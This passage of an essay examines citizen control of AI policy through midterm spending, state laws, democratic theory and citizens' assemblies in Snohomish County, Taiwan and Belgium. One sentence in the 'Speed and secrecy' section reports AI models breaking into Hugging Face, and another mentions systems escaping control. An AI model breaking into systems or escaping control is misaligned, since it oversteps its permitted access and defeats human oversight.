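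The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost even though more was spent to help him than to defeat him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally by defeating Bores.

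In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage lists, having backed the Republican in each. Two groups that wanted to make AI money a political liability reported that all 11 of their targets lost, but Husted is on both lists, so there were actually ten. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans.

Public First supported candidates from both parties. Among those Gage names, all four Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans did. If support for AI regulation had decided these races, the Republicans should have done better. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First. Party seems to explain the results much better than candidates' positions on AI do.

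Funds can also inflate their win rates by backing favourites. White reports that the crypto fund Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI funds also turned to safe seats. By late October, according to Sledge, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive races in the general election. Money spent on a certain winner can't change who wins, but it may earn that legislator's gratitude, and the threat of a well-funded opponent can frighten others. Legislators' votes on AI bills in 2027 will be a better test of these effects than election results.

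### State laws and the fight to override them

Three large states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The details in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
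| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

State legislators passed these laws without a ballot measure, and it is hard to say how much public opinion contributed. Experts and safety groups also campaigned for such rules, and Anthropic endorsed the Californian one. The public's wishes did not determine the details. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before he signed SB 53. New York's legislature passed a RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the maximum fell to $1 million. Kahn reports that Anthropic was taking in money at a pace of $65 billion a year in August 2026, or about $1 million every eight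 minutes.

Congress could still pre-empt these laws, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this provision in July by 99 votes to 1, after 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected. Later that year, supporters also failed to attach pre-emption to a defence bill.

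President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the threat might discourage a state from passing one. Companies can also sue, as xAI did over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools.

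Pre-emption is also the main aim of the industry's super PACs. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes their campaign to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them. In November, Leading the Future, one of these super PACs, still wanted a single set of national AI rules, while New York was already registering developers under its own law.

There are reasonable arguments for national rules. A developer sells the same model in every state, and fifty sets of rules could be expensive to follow, especially for a small company. Without national rules, California's voters would also be setting standards for people in Texas, who can't vote there. But a federal law that cancelled state rules without replacing them would leave voters in both states with less control. Whether pre-emption weakens citizens therefore depends on what Congress replaces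 the state rules with.

The most ambitious federal proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, had not become law by early December 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with certain "precursor" systems, and pause advanced development. According to Reason's article on the bill, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce the act. Trump opposes a slowdown and could veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

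### Do governments follow average citizens?

Political scientists have asked the same question about policy in general. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed federal policy changes, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the views of middle-income people, high-income people and major interest groups.

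The views of people with middle incomes predicted policy fairly well when Gilens and Page considered them alone. But when they added the affluent and interest groups to the same statistical model, the influence of average citizens fell almost to zero, while that of the other two groups remained substantial. American government also makes any change difficult. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, they got it only about 43% of the time.

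Critics point out that the rich and the middle class usually want the same thing. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found them on the same side of about 90% of the questions in these data. They disagreed on 185, and the rich won 53% of those, a small advantage. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) adds that when two groups' views are so similar, the model can easily underestimate the influence of average citizens.

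Gilens and Page can answer, correctly, that citizens who win only because the affluent agree with them have no power of their own. But the data can't show what would happen if the affluent changed their minds on all the questions where the groups agree. The critics have weakened the claim that average citizens have no influence, but they haven't shown that average citizens have much. The data also end in 2002, eight years before the first super PACs.

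For AI, the finding about interest groups may matter more than the one about the rich. AI companies disagree with one another, unions and child-safety groups have become involved, and most of the public wants rules. Regulation is therefore more likely to pass than if every organised interest opposed it, but its content may reflect the wishes of whichever companies support it.

Public attention also affects who wins. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper found that managers usually got their way on corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan when voters paid little attention. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared opinion and policy on 39 issues in the American states and found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on issues that got more public attention. In AI policy, data centres get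 a lot of attention but the definition of a critical safety incident gets almost none, so companies have more influence over that definition.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

In South Korea, an election was followed by a change in how people use AI. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government wanted schools to adopt digital textbooks that used AI to adapt lessons to each pupil. Many parents and teachers objected because they worried about screen time and untested software, and more than 50,000 people signed a petition in 2024 to postpone the plan.

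In December 2024 the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, passed a bill to reclassify the books from official textbooks to optional teaching materials. The acting president vetoed it in January 2025, and the books reached classrooms in March. After the opposition's candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won the presidency in June, the Assembly passed the change again in August, this time without a veto. The number of schools using the books roughly halved in the next term.

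Parents and teachers had made the issue prominent, the parties disagreed about it, and the winners acted. But few Koreans are likely to have chosen a president because of textbooks. The election took place because Yoon had declared martial law and lost his office. As in the American midterms, much larger issues decided who won, and AI policy changed because the winning party already had a position on it. The decision was also much easier to carry out than a halt to frontier AI would be, because schools could go back to ordinary books. Publishers who had invested heavily in the software objected, but they had far less money and influence than OpenAI or Google.

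## Should citizens be the ones to decide?

South Korea's parents and teachers largely got their way over AI textbooks, but this doesn't show that they were right about the books or that the choice should have been theirs. Many people who want governments to steer AI would leave the decisions to people other than citizens. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to make AI benefit society. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore objects that their statement treats society only as a beneficiary.

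Citizens can decide about AI without voting on every rule. They can elect a parliament that leaves technical details to engineers, as long as citizens can replace the parliament and the parliament can overrule the engineers. Some writers also want ordinary people to take a direct part. The arguments for citizens' power rest on fairness, freedom and good judgement, and they justify different amounts of power.

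### A say in what affects you

The argument from fairness has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it.
2. Rules about AI are collective decisions that affect nearly everyone, including people who never use it.
3. So nearly everyone should be able to influence those rules.

Philosophers call the first premise the all-affected principle. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) think its simplicity attracts many people. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* traces it back at least to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all".

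The second premise is easy to accept, since a job applicant doesn't choose the software that rejects her. The first premise is too broad. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that if four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all four deeply, yet none of them has a right to vote on it. A defender can limit the principle to binding decisions made for a whole society. It would then cover a law on hiring software, but not a company's choice of a voice for its chatbot.

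Even with this limit, the principle doesn't specify how much influence people should have, and a vote every four years might satisfy it. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on citizens choosing well, since people can have a claim to a say in a decision even if somebody else would make it better.

### Power that nobody can check

The argument from freedom starts with an idea the philosopher Philip Pettit developed. A slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time. Power over other people is therefore a problem when nobody can check it, even if the powerful behave well.

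AI companies have some power of this kind. OpenAI passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Landemore, and could change overnight what its chatbot tells them about an election. In November 2023 its board fired Sam Altman, then took him back within days under pressure from employees and investors. Users had no part in either decision. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas responded by calling for citizens' assemblies to hold AI companies to account. *How to Make AI*, by the campaign group One Project, applies the same reasoning to governments and to AI systems themselves, and concludes that only democratic control is acceptable.

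That conclusion follows only if citizens are the best check on power. Courts, competitors and unions can check it too, and one voter among millions has very little control. But courts need laws to enforce, and competition doesn't help much if every large company does the same thing. Elections also let people remove their rulers without the rulers' agreement. The argument from freedom makes a strong case for this power, but a weaker one for involving the public in everyday decisions.

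### Condorcet's jury theorem

Landemore has also argued, in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013), that a large, diverse group can make better decisions than a few experts. She draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which varied groups of problem-solvers can beat groups of the best individuals, because the best tend to get stuck in the same places. Engineers testing a hospital's AI might all overlook that night nurses share one login, which any nurse could tell them. But the model assumes that everyone recognises a better answer once somebody proposes it. That assumption is realistic for the shared login, but not for the question of how much privacy patients should give up.

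An older argument doesn't require people to talk to one another. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a vote between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that each voter has the same chance *p* of choosing correctly and that they vote independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If *p* is more than half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

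With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation for larger groups gives these results:

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
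|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

So the theorem supports democracy only if voters do better than a coin toss. If a common misunderstanding makes them slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have an objectively correct answer, as Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems*. One such question is whether a face-recognition system misidentifies more than one person in a thousand. But whether the police should use the system depends partly on how people weigh safety against privacy, and a majority can't be right about that in the same way.

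### When voters ask the same chatbot

Real voters read the same newspapers and listen to the same politicians, so their mistakes were never independent. A popular chatbot could make them even less independent. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) uses a standard model in which each voter follows a shared "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise relies on her own judgement.

Suppose 101 voters decide by majority, and each has a 30% chance of following a chatbot that is right 86% of the time. Otherwise, they use their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time. When the chatbot is right, the majority almost always is too. When it is wrong, each voter is right only 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6), and the majority is right about 5% of the time. Overall, the majority is right about 87% of the time, compared with 98% if nobody used the chatbot, even though each voter's accuracy rises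 from 60% to about 68%.

This happens only if enough people follow the chatbot. Karge gives the share of followers below which a very large electorate will still almost certainly be right. For voters who are right 60% of the time, that share is one in six.

An accuracy of 86% is close to what a nonprofit found shortly before the American midterms, when it put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. McQue (2026) reported on the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. The error rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some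 of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because of how the researchers accessed it, though the nonprofit said it got comparable answers on the website.

Because the chatbots differ so much, people who use different ones won't all make the same mistakes. But one group of voters can still get more of the errors. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in ten states and found that 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, but only 55% of Spanish ones. The researchers chose states with changing or disputed rules, so the national figures may be better.

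NPR's own test is more relevant to Condorcet's theorem than wrong deadlines are, since a wrong deadline can stop someone voting but doesn't tell her whom to vote for. Four of the five chatbots first declined to recommend candidates but eventually listed some to suit a voter's views. Such requests seem rare, since Anthropic found them in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. But many more people may pick up their view of an issue from a chatbot without asking how to vote. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the answers of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in 88 countries. If so, chatbots might push many voters in the same direction on questions that have no correct answer.

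Asking several chatbots helps less than people might expect. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that AI advisers that make similar errors can all be wrong at once more often than independent advisers.

A shared source can still be an improvement. ChatGPT now takes voting information from a service that compiles it with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). This makes its users less independent, but more likely to have the correct deadline for voting. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a general tension between voters' independence and their competence. They reject the idea that huge groups are infallible, but still think larger groups are more reliable than small ones. This claim is more believable than Condorcet's and is enough for a modest defence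 of democracy.

### Rule by the informed

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. If jurors convicted a man without listening to the evidence, nobody should enforce the verdict. Elections also impose serious decisions on people by force, including those who voted the other way. But a single vote hardly ever changes the result, so most voters have little reason to learn about the issues. Brennan concludes that people have a right to competent government, and that it is permissible to base political power partly on knowledge. He considers exams for voters and extra votes for the well informed.

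AI is hard to understand, which strengthens Brennan's argument. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites several studies that found that people without technical training understand AI poorly. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) also gives Brennan some mathematical support, arguing that an arbitrarily chosen electorate almost certainly won't satisfy the theorem unless the votes of more rational people count for more.

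The difference between facts and values is the best answer to Brennan. An engineer knows more than a nurse about how often a model makes mistakes, but this gives him no special authority on how many mistakes are acceptable in exchange for shorter waiting times.

Experts and the public can disagree widely about what AI will do, yet agree fairly closely about regulation. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts and 5,400 other adults. According to its 2025 report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The public was also more likely to expect fewer jobs (64%, against 39% of experts). But almost equal shares, 56% of experts and 58% of the public, worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

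Brennan could reply that a better-informed public would share the experts' optimism, and it might, but the experts surveyed work in the field and can expect to gain from it. The number of jobs AI destroys also depends on economics and politics, in which computer scientists have no special training. Even a correct forecast wouldn't settle whether the effect was positive, because a person who loses her job and a person who owns shares can agree about what will happen and rate it differently. Fisher and Severini add that experts' disagreements over whether AI will transform society rest largely on assumptions about history, not on technical knowledge.

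Brennan also discusses a more careful system, in which everyone votes and takes a test of basic facts, and statisticians then estimate what the same public would have chosen if fully informed. This corrects for factual mistakes while keeping people's values, so it avoids much of the objection. But somebody has to write the test, and AI companies would have a strong interest in which "facts" about AI it included. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Brennan is right that ignorant decisions can wrong people, but governments can reduce that danger by informing voters and leaving measurements to experts, without giving anyone the power to grade voters.

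### Too much participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) accepts democratic government but opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that not every such decision needs special public approval, and that existing institutions already do much of what wider participation is meant to do. The time and money that participation takes can also create new injustices, and participants may overlook moral problems beyond the decision they are considering. He would rather make public agencies more democratic.

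Most of this is persuasive for routine decisions. If a hospital had to hold a public meeting about every scheduling tool, retired people with free evenings would have more influence than nurses on night shifts. But his point about existing institutions depends on how well they work. The European unit that evaluates AI models has so few staff that it may need outside help. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they accept that democratizing AI may have real drawbacks.

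### Leaving it to individuals and markets

Liberals object that many choices about AI shouldn't be made collectively. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against democracy that looks for the majority's true values and makes everyone live by them. A free society stops Christians from forcing other people to go to church, even if they are the majority.

Markets also handle disagreement well. If 60% of people want a blunt chatbot and 40% want a gentle one, a vote gives everyone the blunt one, but a market can supply both. This is a good reason to let adults decide whether to use an assistant and which one.

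Respect for individual choice is a poor reason to leave everything to customers, because the person who pays for an AI system is often not the person it harms. The victim of a sexual deepfake didn't buy the app that made it. Job applicants can't avoid hiring software by applying elsewhere when most employers use similar systems. People with more money also have more influence on what companies build. Liberals already accept rules against harming others. Somebody must decide what counts as harm, and where people disagree, the arguments from fairness and freedom both favour leaving that decision to citizens rather than to the companies that profit.

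### Speed and secrecy

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could have held a vote on how to respond. Security officials also can't consult the public about a flaw in a power station's software, because publishing it would let attackers use it. If AI develops quickly, more decisions may have to be made quickly or in secret. Landemore would prefer a global process lasting several years, but she proposes starting with an online consultation because there may not be enough time.

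Democracies already have a solution to part of this problem. A parliament can set an inflation target and let central bankers choose interest rates, without a debate before each decision. It could similarly decide in advance when officials may shut down an AI system, require them to justify each shutdown afterwards, and remove them if they abuse that power.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because it can hide a choice about values inside a technical decision. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls, and secret court orders later authorised this. The public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The programme needed experts to run it, but whether Americans should give up this much privacy was a question about values. Claims of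 urgency deserve similar scrutiny, since a company that is winning a race benefits if people believe there is no time to consult anyone.

### People who have no vote

An American law on AI could put a Kenyan translator out of work, but she can't vote in American elections. Fung and Gray note that democracies organised by territory give people like her no democratic way to protect their interests. The all-affected principle seems to require one, but taken literally it may require far too much. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued that everyone who might be affected by a decision should be included in making it, which would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* calls this the only coherent reading, but concludes that it defeats the principle's original purpose of drawing boundaries.

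Less ambitious arrangements are possible. Governments can negotiate treaties for their citizens, or let foreigners give evidence and sue for harm. Landemore wants a global consultation to produce a statement of principles with moral authority like that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would give the translator a voice but no power to block the law.

Future generations can't even give evidence. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* offers a way out of this problem by arguing that we can't affect people who live several generations from now. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a related argument. Large policies change who meets and has children, so within a century or two they lead to different people being born. Those people can't complain that another policy would have made them better off, because under that policy they wouldn't have existed. But if we left them a terrible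 world, we would still have done wrong. The paper accepts that we have to make moral decisions about the future, and argues that democracy is then more useful for finding good answers than for adding up interests.

Voters may neglect future generations, but so may companies that report to shareholders every quarter. One way to protect future people is to avoid decisions that they can't undo. A later parliament can repeal a ban on AI tutors, but it may be unable to recall an open-weight model or switch off a system that has escaped control. This favours caution about such releases, though delay can also lead to deaths.

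### Majorities that harm minorities

A majority may want a use of AI that harms other people. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that many face-matching programs confused two Black or Asian people 10 to 100 times as often as two white people, although the gaps were much smaller for some.

A hypothetical city votes on police cameras that use such a program. For 900,000 residents, the extra safety is worth €10 a year each. The other 100,000 belong to a minority that the software often misidentifies, and each of them loses the equivalent of €200. The cameras win by nine votes to one, even though they do €20 million in harm and bring only €9 million in benefits.

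Angell and Huseby discuss whether people with more at stake should have more votes. If votes in this city were proportional to stakes, the minority would win. But if each member of the minority lost only €50, the total harm would be €5 million and the cameras would pass again, even though each of them would lose five times as much as anyone else gained. Somebody would also have to measure everyone's stakes, and people would have good reason to exaggerate them.

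Rights protect minorities more reliably because they don't depend on the totals. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system for detecting possible benefit fraud that officials had used in poor neighbourhoods. Parliament had authorised it, but the court found that the law violated the right to private life. Such rights limit what citizens may decide, but this is consistent with the argument from freedom, since a majority that nobody can check can also dominate people.

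### China's rules without elections

China makes political choices about AI without competitive national elections, often quickly. Its rules for public chatbots and other generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU's first AI bans didn't apply until 2025.

Some Chinese rules protect ordinary people from companies. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps kept shortening the time allowed for each trip, which pushed riders to speed and run red lights. The article caused public outrage. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require such platforms to protect workers' rights when setting orders, pay and hours. They also let users switch off personalised recommendations and bar companies from using algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices.

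The government also listens to comments on its drafts. An early version of the chatbot rules would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required them only to take effective measures to improve the data. So people can influence policy without elections, but officials choose whose objections to listen to.

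The limits of this system are clearest when the government itself causes harm. The chatbot rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which keeps criticism of the Communist Party out of their answers. In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed an app that police used in Xinjiang, where many of China's Uyghurs live. The app flagged people for investigation over lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Uyghurs could not vote out the officials responsible or challenge the surveillance in an independent court. Minorities in democracies also suffer abuses, but they usually have more ways to expose and stop them.

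Many Chinese people may support their government's approach to AI, but consent is hard to measure where criticism is risky. When asked directly in surveys, around nine in ten say they support the government. In a 2024 study, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used a method that hid individual answers and put the figure at 50–70% at most.

China's government has written competent AI rules, and protected people from companies, without asking voters to approve them. The country also became much richer without elections, although *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu et al., 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over 25 years on average. So good outcomes don't always require citizens' consent, at least if we measure them by income or safety from fraud.

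Consent may matter more for noticing and correcting disasters. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. In China, tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961, partly because local officials falsified harvest reports and nobody could safely contradict them. Officials could also overlook software that wrongly cut off people's benefits if nobody could safely contradict them, though the damage would be far smaller.

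## How citizens' assemblies and public consultations work on AI

People who want a say in public policy between elections can usually go to a hearing. Those who turn up are often older, retired homeowners, while younger working families tend to be absent, according to a facilitator in KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Organisers of a citizens' assembly try to hear from a more typical group by choosing residents by lottery. These residents hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* cites a count of 733 such processes worldwide between 1986 and October 2023, on subjects from abortion to urban planning.

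### One assembly, step by step

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has about 870,000 residents. In May and June 2026 it held the first American assembly on AI that its organisers know of.

The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to support an assembly, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). Councilmembers Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, proposed AI as the subject. Journalists had found officials in nearby cities using ChatGPT for speeches, policy documents and replies to residents. The assembly had to advise on how the county government should use AI, not on what companies may build or sell.

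Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran the Snohomish County assembly on AI, mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* explains that a tool called Panel then drew a representative group at random from the people who replied. The 40 people selected resembled the county in age, gender, race and geography. Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 of them came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end. Each received $500 for about 40 hours, which is less than the state's minimum wage, and the organisers provided childcare.

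**Hearing evidence.** On the first weekend, members questioned professors, technology executives and a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of AI tools the county used, including cameras that read licence plates and software that helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. Some were surprised, and one wanted to know why they were there if the county had already started using AI.

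Members worked at tables of eight, and facilitators moved them between tables. They often wrote down an idea and discussed it with one other person first, because not everyone is ready to speak to a full room. They also acted out scenes, such as a caller reporting a heart attack to an AI operator that doesn't treat the call as urgent. Then they drafted proposals and stuck comments on one another's drafts. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a 5% limit.

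Members voted anonymously on their phones and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, each of which needed 80% support to pass (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*). Under these recommendations, the county would tell residents when they are dealing with AI, leave final decisions to humans, and have an employee check any automated result that harms someone. A new oversight board of experts, residents and staff would handle later questions.

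The organisers expected the council to explain which proposals it would adopt, which it would reject and why. In July the council formally recognised the assembly's work, which commits it to very little (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Mead thought he and his colleagues probably couldn't adopt everything, but said he would be disappointed if they simply filed the proposals away. The notice for New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a public discussion held in November, mentions the 35 recommendations but no county law resulting from them.

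The 80% rule had a large effect on the outcome. It blocked one of the few proposals about jobs, which was for the county to use AI as a tool for its employees without replacing whole departments. The proposal got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the threshold, and six people were enough to block any proposal. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, and officials are unlikely to admit that they broke this recommendation. The final report included the proposals that got between 50% and 80%, so the council can still take them up.

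### What 40 people can represent

Suppose the organisers had drawn 40 names in a simple lottery, without adjusting for age or race. A group that makes up 10% of the population has a 90% chance of missing each seat, so the chance that it gets no seats at all is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Smaller groups do much worse, as does everyone when members drop out:

| Group's share of the population | Chance of no members among 40 | Chance of no members among 29 |
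|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 13% | 23% |
| 1% | 67% | 75% |

Adjusting the lottery fixes this for the characteristics that organisers choose. They can reserve four of the 40 seats for a group that makes up a tenth of the county. But they can't reserve seats for every group that AI might affect, such as people on housing benefit or people with a speech impediment who have to talk to an automated operator.

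The assembly's votes are also imprecise. If half the population supports a proposal, the usual 95% margin of error for a random sample of 40 people is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40), or about 15 percentage points. For 29 people, it is about 18 points. AP-NORC's poll on the pace of AI had a margin of about 3 points.

A high threshold makes up for some of this. If exactly half the county would support a proposal after the same discussions, the chance that at least 24 of 29 randomly chosen people would vote for it is about one in 3,700. So random error alone probably didn't produce many of Snohomish's 35 approvals.

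However, the members were not a random sample, because people choose whether to answer the letter. If a fifth of residents cared strongly about AI and were three times as likely to volunteer as everyone else, they would make up 43% of the volunteers, and balancing the group by age and race might not change that. The members also spent three weekends persuading one another, so their votes were not independent. A second assembly with different members might have settled on other proposals.

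For these reasons, an assembly's authority can't rest on its accuracy as a poll. A trial jury is a better comparison. Twelve jurors don't measure public opinion, but people accept their verdict because the jurors heard the evidence and had nothing to gain from the result. An assembly can claim something similar if its evidence was balanced and it gives reasons that outsiders can check. Its proposals then deserve serious consideration, but this doesn't give 29 people the right to make law for 870,000.

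### Taiwan's scam advertisements

Taiwan's government consulted ten times as many people for a much shorter time. In 2024 fraudsters were using deepfakes in online advertisements, and the digital minister, Audrey Tang, wanted to stop them without censorship. Her ministry texted 200,000 random numbers to ask for ideas. On 23 March, 447 people met online for an afternoon in an event the ministry ran with Stanford and a local university, according to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

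The organisers surveyed participants before and after the discussion, and 436 completed both surveys. These surveys are better evidence of whether deliberation changes minds than the stories from Snohomish, where one member arrived hoping to stop the county using AI and left seeing its value for translation. Tang has said that more than 85% supported a package of measures that included making social media companies liable for losses from scam advertisements they carried. But according to Participedia, an online record of such projects, 12 of the 44 discussion groups consisted of people who work in digital fields. The full group was therefore less typical of the public than Tang suggests when she calls it statistically the same as the wider population.

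Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) credits the participants with ideas that became Articles 30 to 32 of a draft law against fraud. The law took effect on 31 July 2024, just over four months after they met. It requires large platforms to disclose who commissioned and paid for an advertisement, and platforms must quickly take down fraudulent advertisements once officials report them. Parliament made the final decision, and the evidence that the assembly influenced it comes mainly from the ministry, which organised the assembly.

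Tang later said that people in Taiwan no longer saw these deepfake advertisements on Facebook or YouTube and that "the problem is solved." Other sources contradict this. Taiwan News reported that Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam advertisements in the first quarter of 2025, and that police described an "endless loop" of monitoring and reporting them. According to Taipei Times (2025), Taipei's city government alone notified Meta of 1,763 violations on Facebook in less than four weeks that summer.

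The ministry fined Meta NT$1 million in May 2025 for failing to disclose who was behind two advertisements. Taipei Times reported a second fine, of NT$15 million, over 23 more cases. A third, of NT$2.5 million, followed in August. The three fines totaled about US$600,000, which is less than Meta's revenue for two minutes.

Scam advertisements kept appearing in Taiwan in 2026. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (*Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*, 2026), Meta says it removed 10.9 million of them there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, nearly 400,000 a month. Meta may have been catching more advertisements, or fraudsters may have been posting more, and the figure doesn't show how many people still saw them.

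The best evidence of success is a fall in the money people lost to online scams. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from the American defence research centre DKI APCSS, reports that these losses fell by 50% in the first year of Taiwan's wider campaign against fraud. That campaign also used AI to detect suspicious bank accounts and gave the public a new way to report advertisements, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to the three articles. Taiwan is a good example of a consultation followed quickly by a law. The law probably helped, but it has not solved the problem.

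### Belgium's panel and the universities

Belgium organised a citizens' panel on AI while it held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council in the first half of 2024. Sixty people, chosen by lot, met for three weekends between February and April and wrote messages about how the EU should handle the technology. They could only advise, and they met too late to affect the most important decision. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it while the panel was still meeting. The panel could still inform how governments apply the act, but citizens have much less influence over a law once politicians have made the compromises needed to pass it.

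Universities can act on advice more directly because they write many of their own rules. People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* describes six universities that let students help make rules about AI. Students know how their classmates use chatbots, and a rule that ignores this will probably fail. But students also have an interest in lenient rules for assignments, and teachers in work that is easy to mark, so a fair process needs both groups. Universities are good places to experiment because they can change a bad rule the next term. However, they have no say over how developers train the models their students use.

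### When AI companies ask the public

AI companies have run consultations too. The best known is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic carried out in 2023 with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", which was then a list of principles. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's, casting some 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements.

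Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a public constitution, about half of which overlapped with the company's own. It then trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias against social groups. The experiment showed that a company can train a model on public input without making it noticeably less capable.

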